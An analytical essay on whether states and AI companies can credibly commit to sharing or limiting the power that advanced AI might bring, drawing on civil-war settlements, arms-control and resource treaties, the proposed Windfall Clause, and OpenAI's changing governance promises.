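A state ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off only if it breaks its word, usually by making a public promise that puts its reputation at stake. An aggressive state can make the same promise, but if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from dominance, even it would rather keep its word. Reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. As Patell and Guest point out, American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gains by it, and foreign governments will struggle to punish a state that no longer needs them. Some deterrent would remain, since a government might not enjoy ruling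 the world as a tyrant when it could simply outgrow its rivals, but Patell and Guest do not expect this to be enough.

A state pays reducible costs in advance and recovers them if it later behaves well. For example, it might place valuable assets in escrow with a third party. An aggressive state could make the same deposit, but if the deposit were at least as large as the gain from dominance, the state would do better to behave and get its deposit back. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising signals because it doesn't rely on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have leverage. The size of the deposit is again the difficulty, since in Forethought's example a government that now owns 10 units would have to put up 5,000.

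Tying hands and reducible costs can work without revealing what kind of state is making the promise. These signals reduce what the state would gain by breaking its promise, so the rival needs to know only that the loss is large enough and that the state can't escape it. An aggressive state would refuse to give such a signal, and so reveal its aims, only if it preferred immediate war to an advantage it couldn't use. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make an abuse of power very difficult or impossible rather than just less rewarding.

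### Is partial reassurance enough?

Patell and Guest answer the pessimists by dropping the assumption that the rival is sure the other state will gain a decisive advantage. A real government might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to gaining one, or that the United States would abuse it. Each doubt makes a preventive war less attractive, so the United States might need to reduce the rival's fear only a little.

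For example, suppose a rival will tolerate a 10% risk of domination. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk is 15%, so the rival prefers war. If imperfect measures halve the chance of abuse to 30%, the overall risk falls to 7.5% and the rival does not go to war. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the measures would have to restrain the United States only until then.

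This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an imperfect promise is worthless, but it depends on doubts that could fade as AI improves. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced that the United States would soon be able to dominate it and would want to. They also note that analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the risk is significant, especially because of commitment problems.

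Partial reassurance that the winner would keep its promise could also persuade rivals to sign a power-sharing agreement. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to win, and both keep racing but promise that the winner will hand over half. A cautious government that intends to keep its own promise would gain by signing if it saw more than about an 8% chance that the other would keep its promise too. If it had to stop racing and depend entirely on the other's promise, it would need a chance of more than 54%. A risk-neutral government would need near certainty in both cases.

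However, a loser's willingness to take a chance on the promise doesn't make the winner keep it. A promise to share is harder to keep than a promise of restraint. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained state gains nothing from dominance, so it isn't tempted to break its word. Almost any winner, including a decent one, would be tempted to break a promise of an equal split, because it could then spend another 5,000 units on its own citizens. Choosing peaceful leaders would therefore do less to protect a power-sharing agreement than it would to protect a promise of restraint.

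A smaller promise would be easier to keep. The next table applies Forethought's model to agreements in which the winner guarantees the loser a set amount and keeps the rest. The benefit is how much a cautious government with an even chance of winning would gain from the agreement compared with a race, as a percentage of what it would gain from an equal split.

| Units guaranteed to the loser | Benefit, compared with an equal split | Chance of success above which a cautious leader breaks the deal | Penalty that deters a leader certain of success (units) |
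|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 99.99% | 10 |
| 100 | 59% | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 98.9% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 92.5% | 5,000 |

A guarantee of 10 units is close to a promise of restraint, since it lets the loser keep what it has today. Enforcing it requires a penalty no larger than what each country already owns. A guarantee of 1,000 units would provide most of the benefit of an equal split, with only a fifth of the temptation to break the agreement. Patell and Guest's case for partial reassurance therefore applies fairly well to a modest guarantee, but much less well to an equal split.

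The table leaves out the loser's ability to defend its share. A country with a tenth of the world's resources is a less tempting target than one with half, but its share may also be easier to seize.

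## How have past agreements to share or limit power fared?

Governments and rebels who negotiate an end to a civil war face a commitment problem much like the one in an AI race. They have to form one state with one army, so each side must disband the forces it could use to punish the other for cheating. Political scientists have studied enough of these settlements to compare them statistically. Treaties between great powers are fewer and harder to compare, but their histories show in more detail how agreements last or fail.

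### Civil wars and outside guarantors

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, by the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997), examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only about 20% of civil wars in that period ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. (Walter's *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* gives 29% for civil wars since 1940, so the figure depends on what one counts.) Walter's explanation is that states keep their armies after signing a peace treaty, so they are roughly where they were before if the other side cheats, whereas a rebel group that has disarmed may not survive. Even a plan that is 95% safe can look too dangerous to people who expect a massacre if it fails.

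The parties could often agree on terms. They held serious talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a ceasefire. Walter counted a settlement as a success only if it came out of real bargaining, left the opposition intact and ended the war for at least five years. An outside guarantee could range from a foreign leader's public promise of protection to the deployment of 10,000 troops or more.

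| Civil wars ending 1940–90 | Number of wars | Settlements that lasted five years |
|---|---|---|
| Serious talks and an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Serious talks but no outside guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No serious talks | 24 | 0 |

Walter compares the six guaranteed cases with the other 35, which exaggerates the contrast because 24 of the 35 had no agreement to guarantee. But the difference is large even among the 17 wars with talks. If guarantees had no effect and the eight successes fell among those wars at random, the chance that all six guaranteed cases would be successes would be about 0.2%.

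Settlement was also more common in wars that were long, stalemated or had high death tolls, but these correlations were much weaker, at 0.33 to 0.38 compared with 0.84 for a guarantee. Settlement was no more likely when the stakes were easy to divide. Only one of seven separatist wars ended in a settlement, which casts doubt on the idea that rivals who can't share control could split the territory instead.

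The two successes without a guarantor were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives divided political posts equally and took turns at the presidency, so an equal split can work. But the parties in both countries lacked organised armies of their own that could launch a surprise attack, so no party had to go through a period of being defenceless.

Elsewhere, detailed power-sharing and foreign troops partly substituted for each other. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee in the study, a promise by Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia. But it gave the South its own government and tax revenue, and divided the southern army command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement provided for little more than a four-member coalition cabinet, but 14,000 American troops backed it.

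Both protections can fail over time. Ethiopian officers overthrew Haile Selassie in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the southern government, and the country went back to war. Walter still counts Sudan as a success, because the peace had lasted more than five years. The study also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

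### Do power-sharing terms keep the peace?

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, looked only at wars that ended in negotiation, 38 of them between 1945 and 1998. They sorted the settlement terms into four kinds by the type of power that former enemies shared or divided: political, territorial, military or economic. They then used survival analysis, which relates the features of a settlement to how long peace lasts and can include cases where peace still holds when the data end. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, summarizes this line of research as finding that countries whose agreements contain more power-sharing institutions tend to have a lower risk of renewed war.

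Carrying out an agreement's terms seems to matter too. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), Hoddie and Hartzell studied 16 peace agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties had fully carried out the military terms.

Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”*, reach the opposite conclusion, finding that power-sharing does not prevent renewed conflict and that the way a war ended affects whether a country adopts it. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. James Fearon and David Laitin counted only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, far fewer than Hartzell and Hoddie. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (2020), which reviews the research and replicates a broad set of earlier results,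 still identifies important open questions.

A larger difficulty is that nobody assigns guarantees or power-sharing terms at random. Suppose there are 20 settlements, ten easy ones with a 90% chance of lasting and ten hard ones with a 10% chance. If foreign governments guarantee only the easy ones, about 90% of guaranteed settlements will last, compared with about 10% of the others, even if the guarantee does nothing. Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose negotiators write power-sharing terms only into the hard settlements, and the terms raise their chance of lasting from 10% to 40%. About 60% of settlements with power-sharing will still fail, compared with about 10% of those without it.

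Walter reduces the first problem by counting only talks that the parties seem to have entered in good faith, and accepts that a guarantee can't end a war the combatants want to continue. But a guarantor may also stay because the peace is going well. Outside forces left Laos and Vietnam after ceasefires in the 1970s and fighting resumed, and Walter counts both as wars without a guarantee. Hoddie and Hartzell's result has a similar weakness, since former enemies who already trust each other are more likely to merge their armies as promised.

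The evidence that outside guarantees help is fairly strong, though it comes from very few cases. The evidence on whether power-sharing terms help is mixed. Two superpowers would have no guarantor strong enough to punish either of them, but they have an advantage over rebels because they can make a deal without disarming.

### Battleships in fixed shares

States have made many agreements while keeping their armed forces, and four of them are relevant to AI in different ways. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often treaties fail. Governments also tend to sign limits they expect to find tolerable, so even decades of compliance may not mean that a treaty restrained anyone.

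The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came closest to dividing power in set shares. The United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at great expense and expected to build more. With France and Italy, they agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), then the main measure of naval strength. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties scrapped dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new capital ships for ten years.

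Japan asked for 70% of the American share but accepted 60%, partly because it would have done worse in an open race against American industry. The United States and Britain also promised not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific, which left Japan the strongest naval power near its own coasts. American codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators could insist on that figure.

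The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took three years or more to build, in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch, so nobody could hide a new fleet. Smaller violations were easier to hide. Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and the British confirmed it only when one of them, the *Gorizia*, docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

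The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set no penalty for violations, so the injured parties could only respond by building more ships themselves. The treaty also capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the navies competed in building cruisers until another treaty limited those in 1930.

The arrangement ended because Japan changed, a case of the type shift problem. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who had always resented the ratio gained control of policy. They demanded equality, and when they didn't get it, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The treaty expired in December 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed, hidden behind screens. But Japan had left legally and with two years' notice, and the United States had already started to rebuild its fleet.

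### Antarctica: claims set aside

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed a treaty that left ownership unsettled and did not require any country to give up its claim. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can strengthen its claim or weaken another country's, and no country may make a new claim.

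The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and its inspection rules are unusually broad. Any country with a vote in running the system can send observers to any station at any time, without the host's permission. But violations are hard to punish, because a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it agrees.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted 67 years. It survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the nearby Falkland Islands, and the first serious interest in Antarctic minerals. In 1988 negotiators finished a convention that would have regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048, any country with a vote under the treaty can call a conference to review the ban.

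The Antarctic Treaty is the most encouraging case for getting rivals to settle before they know what is at stake, but it is also the least tested. Mining in Antarctica has never looked profitable, and no country could have used the continent to dominate the others. The parties also agreed only to postpone dividing it, which is easier than handing over a share of something valuable.

### The seabed: a share promised before anyone could mine

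Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to start mining them soon. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to manage it.

Under the rules for sharing, a company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the applicant didn't know which half it would keep, it had no reason to include a worthless half. Mining companies would also have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and member states would have had to help finance it. Production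 limits would have protected countries with mines on land.

President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994, before anyone had mined the seabed commercially, governments revised the convention's mining rules to bring them in. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, the International Seabed Authority's mining company. They also guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council, but kept the areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States, which had won many of the concessions, signed the revision but remained outside because the Senate never approved the convention.

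In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the seabed under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced that it would apply to do so through its American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries explore the seabed under contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the Authority's council responded by ordering an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. The two subsidiaries took the Authority to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the chamber's first contentious case. The chamber issued interim orders on 18 July 2026 but has not ruled on the dispute itself.

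The American process has moved faster. The US ocean agency certified The Metals Company's application to explore, and conservation groups sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company said in November it expected a decision by mid-December on an exploration licence and a permit to mine. The claim areas are large, and The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* compares them with everything the Authority has licensed.

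Other governments have mostly asked for delay. More than 40, including Britain, Brazil and Mexico, support a moratorium on mining in international waters, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). In July, the Authority's council again put off the rules for commercial mining, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

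Companies apply in public, so everyone can see what the United States is doing. But the United States never joined the convention, so it isn't breaking it, and the Authority has power only over its own members and contractors. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law still obliges a non-member to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage beforehand, but this would not give anyone a share of the metal. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes borrowing from the rules against illegal fishing, under which countries turn away ships at their ports and keep the catch out of their markets. Such measures could hurt a mining company that needs foreign customers, but they would do less against a country with a large market of its own.

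Governments agreed to share this resource while its value was uncertain, as advocates of early AI agreements recommend. The countries best able to exploit it then held out until they had better terms, and the strongest of them is now preparing to go ahead alone.

### Nuclear weapons and mutual inspection

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty allowed each country to defend two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The limits on defences were meant to leave both countries' cities exposed to retaliation, so that neither would have much to gain by striking first and each would have less reason to build more missiles.

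Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The two governments had time to argue for six years because a single radar could not protect the Soviet Union from attack.

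The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by withdrawing from it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, because he wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia, by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, objected and renounced START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect, but it could not make the Americans stay. It also had little reason for alarm, since it had thousands of warheads and could overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build. The two countries signed a new treaty on warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect.

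New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each. It allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two regularly exchanged data. These checks broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the last totals the two countries exchanged describe their forces on 1 September 2022.

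New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The world now has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s (Kroenig and Marine, *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, 2026). When the treaty expired, there were reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had publicly offered to keep to the main limits if the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned the offer down, while Lewis writes that Washington never formally answered it. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contains no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China,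 Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

A bargain between two leaders has become harder to sustain because a third country is catching up. Kroenig and Marine cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Lewis gives these recent figures:

| Country | Warheads in the stockpile | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
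| Russia | about 4,600 | 540 (2022) |
| China | more than 600 | about 492 (2025) |

The United States, Russia and China have very different numbers of warheads but fairly similar numbers of missiles and bombers. Lewis therefore proposes that each simply pledge to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers as long as the others do the same. All three are already below that number, and the missiles and bombers can be counted by satellite. A limit on stockpiled warheads would require more extensive inspections than China has ever accepted. Because the pledge would not limit warheads, China could keep adding them, and Lewis presents the pledge only as a way to gain time for talks.

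### What these agreements had that an AI race would lack

A breach of the naval or nuclear agreements could hurt the other parties but not destroy them. Each party kept enough force to defend itself, so it could survive being wrong about the others. In civil wars, settlements that required people to disarm removed that protection, and most of them failed unless an outsider provided security. The parties to an AI agreement would be able to protect themselves only until somebody gained a decisive strategic advantage.

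The parties to these agreements also had time to respond to each other. Shipbuilding took years, and so did the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In an intelligence explosion, even the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal might be too long.

Most of these treaties limited large objects that a foreign government could count. Data centres are large too, but a developer can get much more out of the same chips with a better training method, which satellites could not detect. The navies of the 1920s put their effort into cruisers once battleships were off limits, and AI developers under a limit on chips would have a similar reason to focus on algorithms.

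The Antarctic Treaty has lasted with almost no enforcement because countries had little to gain by cheating, which is unlikely to be true of advanced AI. The agreement to share the proceeds of seabed mining is probably a better comparison for a promise to share the gains from AI, and the United States, the strongest country, never joined it. A treaty between the United States and China would at least include both leading powers from the start, though New START suggests that it might not survive the rise of a third.

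Forethought draws a more hopeful lesson from the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers left their cities exposed to each other's missiles. AI rivals could likewise deliberately give each other a way to disable their AI systems. Each would then need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking the deal, so the other would have more time to react. But the United States gave up the treaty when it decided it wanted defences more, and Russia was safe afterwards only because those defences didn't work well enough to matter.

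## Can AI companies bind themselves in advance?

Companies should find it easier than states to make binding commitments, because courts can enforce contracts against them. But a court acts only when somebody has a legal right to sue, knows enough to prove a breach and wants to win. AI companies have made promises about future power and profit since 2015, and OpenAI has rewritten some of its own.

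### A promise to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed proposal for a binding promise, suggests that AI companies agree to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Each company would sign a contract with a charitable body, the distributor, which would spend the money to benefit people around the world. A court could enforce this contract, unlike the voluntary commitments that AI companies have made to the White House.

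What a company owes depends on its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O’Keefe and colleagues give this schedule as an illustration:

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit in its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

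The small payments in the second bracket have a legal purpose, since a company that has paid them for years would struggle to convince a court that it never meant to be bound by the contract. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since reached it too, with more than $150 billion in pre-tax earnings in 2025, and would owe a few hundred million dollars a year if it had signed. No leading AI company has announced signing such a contract.

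A company might sign to please its customers, to recruit researchers who care about its conduct, or to discourage governments from taxing or nationalising it. It would get these benefits at once and pay much later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning profits large enough to trigger payment from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, its promise costs $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year.

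The cost is low only for a company that signs early. If the same company had an even chance of earning those profits five years from now, the same method would give a cost of about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. A company that expects a windfall therefore has little reason to sign, which is why the proposal describes early commitment as urgent.

### Would a court make the winner pay?

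The right to sue would belong to the distributor, since it signed the contract. Its managers might prefer not to sue if the company chose them or paid their salaries. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees, give it a stake in the business and let it use any AI that would help the company in court. They also suggest letting members of the public challenge how the distributor manages the money, though that would not let them sue the company for failing to pay.

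Courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. American courts often make an exception for pledges to charity, but in California and New York somebody must first have acted in reliance on the pledge. The distributor could turn the promise into an ordinary contract by taking on duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes and publicising the company's donations.

It is also hard to give away income that doesn't exist yet. Courts generally treat such a gift as only a promise to hand over the income later, unless the income will come from something the giver already owns. In 1954 the film producer Gabriel Pascal gave Marianne Speelman a percentage of his future profits from a musical based on the play *Pygmalion*. He died that year, and the musical opened in 1956 as *My Fair Lady*. New York's highest court upheld the gift because Pascal already owned the rights that would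 earn the money. An AI company's windfall might come from a system that nobody has invented yet. The windfall's distributor might then hold only a promise, and would have to compete with other creditors if the company went bankrupt.

Shares would be safer, because they exist today. In one version of the Windfall Clause, the distributor receives shares, or bonds that turn into shares once the company earns a windfall. To avoid legal complications, O'Keefe and colleagues would make these shares non-voting, so the distributor would gain income but no control over AI.

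Damages are hardest to measure if the company breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, for example by selling its most promising system to a company that never signed. A court would then have to value a lost chance. Courts can do this, as in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), where an English actress won £100 because she had missed her chance to compete with 49 other finalists for one of 12 prizes. But judges disregard chances that they consider too speculative, and they could underestimate others. If a company had a 50% chance of coming to owe $1 trillion but the judge thought the chance was 1%, the award would be $10 billion for an expected loss of $500 billion. The contract could leave the valuation to a panel of experts, though the company would want panellists who doubt that a windfall was likely.

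Once the windfall arrives, the sum the company owes is easy to calculate, but it may still do better by refusing to pay. Courts normally award only enough damages to cover the other side's loss, and they won't enforce penalties far beyond it. If the distributor has a 70% chance of winning its $488 billion in court, refusing costs the company about $342 billion on average, plus legal fees, and may also harm its reputation.

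The company could also try to move its profits elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of every subsidiary, and they point out that the law already forbids companies from paying dividends with money they need for their debts. They also argue that selling the valuable system wouldn't help, because the sale price counts as profit too. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the company owes two-thirds under the clause. Shareholders get $1 trillion if the company keeps the system, and less if it sells the system for under $3 trillion.

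This argument works only if the buyer is independent. If the company's investors also owned the buyer, they could sell it the system for $300 billion. They would owe $200 billion under the clause and keep the other $2.8 trillion of value. A court might well treat this as fraud, but the distributor would have to discover the sale and prove the price was too low. The contract also would not bind the company's researchers, who could leave to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

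Shareholders might sue the directors for giving away their money. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allows reasonable corporate donations, and its courts have used the tax-deduction limit for corporate gifts of 10% of taxable income as a guide. A windfall payment could be much larger than that. O’Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were probably reasonable pay at the time. Even if the payments breached the directors' duties, they expect courts to allow them, because stopping them would take away the distributor's rights under the contract.

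The defence based on expected cost is strongest for companies that are unlikely ever to pay. Directors who signed when a windfall already looked likely would be giving away something very valuable, and a court might be less lenient.

All these replies depend on courts still having power over the company. A company that owed a large sum would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the judges. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract can rule this out.

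### Could the clause make a race safer?

A company that expects a share of the benefits even if it loses has less reason to neglect safety in order to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea by adding the clause to an earlier model of an AI race. Each company chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety. If disaster strikes, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much companies mind losing to one another and e = 1 makes losing as bad as disaster.

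If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next company. It chooses more safety when its lead is larger or its rivals are less desperate (a lower e). With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster.

Suppose the winner must now donate 65% of the prize to causes the companies like enough to regard a donation as only 20% as bad as disaster. Losing is then less bad for them, and e effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader now chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, even though it gives up part of the prize, because it no longer risks losing everything. A loser's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.70.

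The companies could also sign before they know their capabilities. In the standard case of Bova and colleagues, with two companies and an e of 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. Promising to donate the whole prize would remove this risk, and both companies would gain by signing if they considered the donations at most about 42% as bad as disaster. With five companies, the risk without a clause rises to 45% and that limit to 67%. Companies therefore have most to gain from the clause in the most dangerous races. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which protects signatories from being undercut but lets a single company block it.

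Bova and colleagues call an early promise credible because companies would usually rather keep it than have no clause, even after they learn who is ahead. Companies would therefore have little reason to leave the agreement during the race. The model assumes that the winner donates after the race, but by then the winner has already avoided disaster and would save the whole sum by refusing. In the example with the 65% donation, if every company believed there was an even chance that the winner would pay, the leader's safety level would fall from 1 to about 0.55.

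### OpenAI's four promises

OpenAI made several promises of this kind while it was small. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and kept it under the nonprofit board's control. It also capped investors' returns, pledged to help a rival that came close to building AGI first, and excluded AGI from its licence to Microsoft.

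OpenAI's nonprofit board tested its control of the company on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board. The board had the legal right to remove him, but using it could have left the nonprofit in charge of a company with few employees.

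In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business and only own shares in it. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the recapitalisation it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit therefore keeps legal control, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so the nonprofit's board was unlikely to overrule the company's.

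The recapitalisation removed the caps on investors' returns. The first investors could have received at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps. The recapitalisation gave everyone ordinary shares, about 26% of them to the Foundation, 27% to Microsoft and 47% to employees and other investors. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

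Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and any later issue of shares. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would now get $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would now get $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion, but worse if there is the kind of enormous windfall the caps were meant for.

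OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the promise closest to a power-sharing agreement. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will likely arrive in 2027, which suggests that a rival might already meet that condition. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close it is to AGI, and no rival has a contractual right to its help. OpenAI has not announced any agreement under this pledge.

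OpenAI's original terms with Microsoft were meant to keep AGI out of a commercial partner's hands. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Under a new agreement in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would still have ended once the panel confirmed AGI, but in April 2026 the companies agreed that payments would continue until 2030 whatever the state of the technology, up to a total limit. As the only parties to the contract, OpenAI and Microsoft could make these changes without the consent of the public, whom the original exclusion was supposed to protect.

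### Who could hold OpenAI to its word?

The people a charity exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so American states rely on their attorneys general to sue on their behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California, which gave both states' attorneys general authority over it. Either could have gone to court to stop the recapitalisation, but both allowed it on conditions. Under those conditions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of major governance changes.

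The attorneys general probably saved the nonprofit's control, but they accepted the end of the caps. When officials can give up one promise to secure another, the public's protection depends on how well they bargain. Officials also have other interests, and California's attorney general obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, where it provides jobs and tax revenue. Both offices also rely heavily on OpenAI for information about systems it hasn't released.

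Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. A lawyer for the defendants replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

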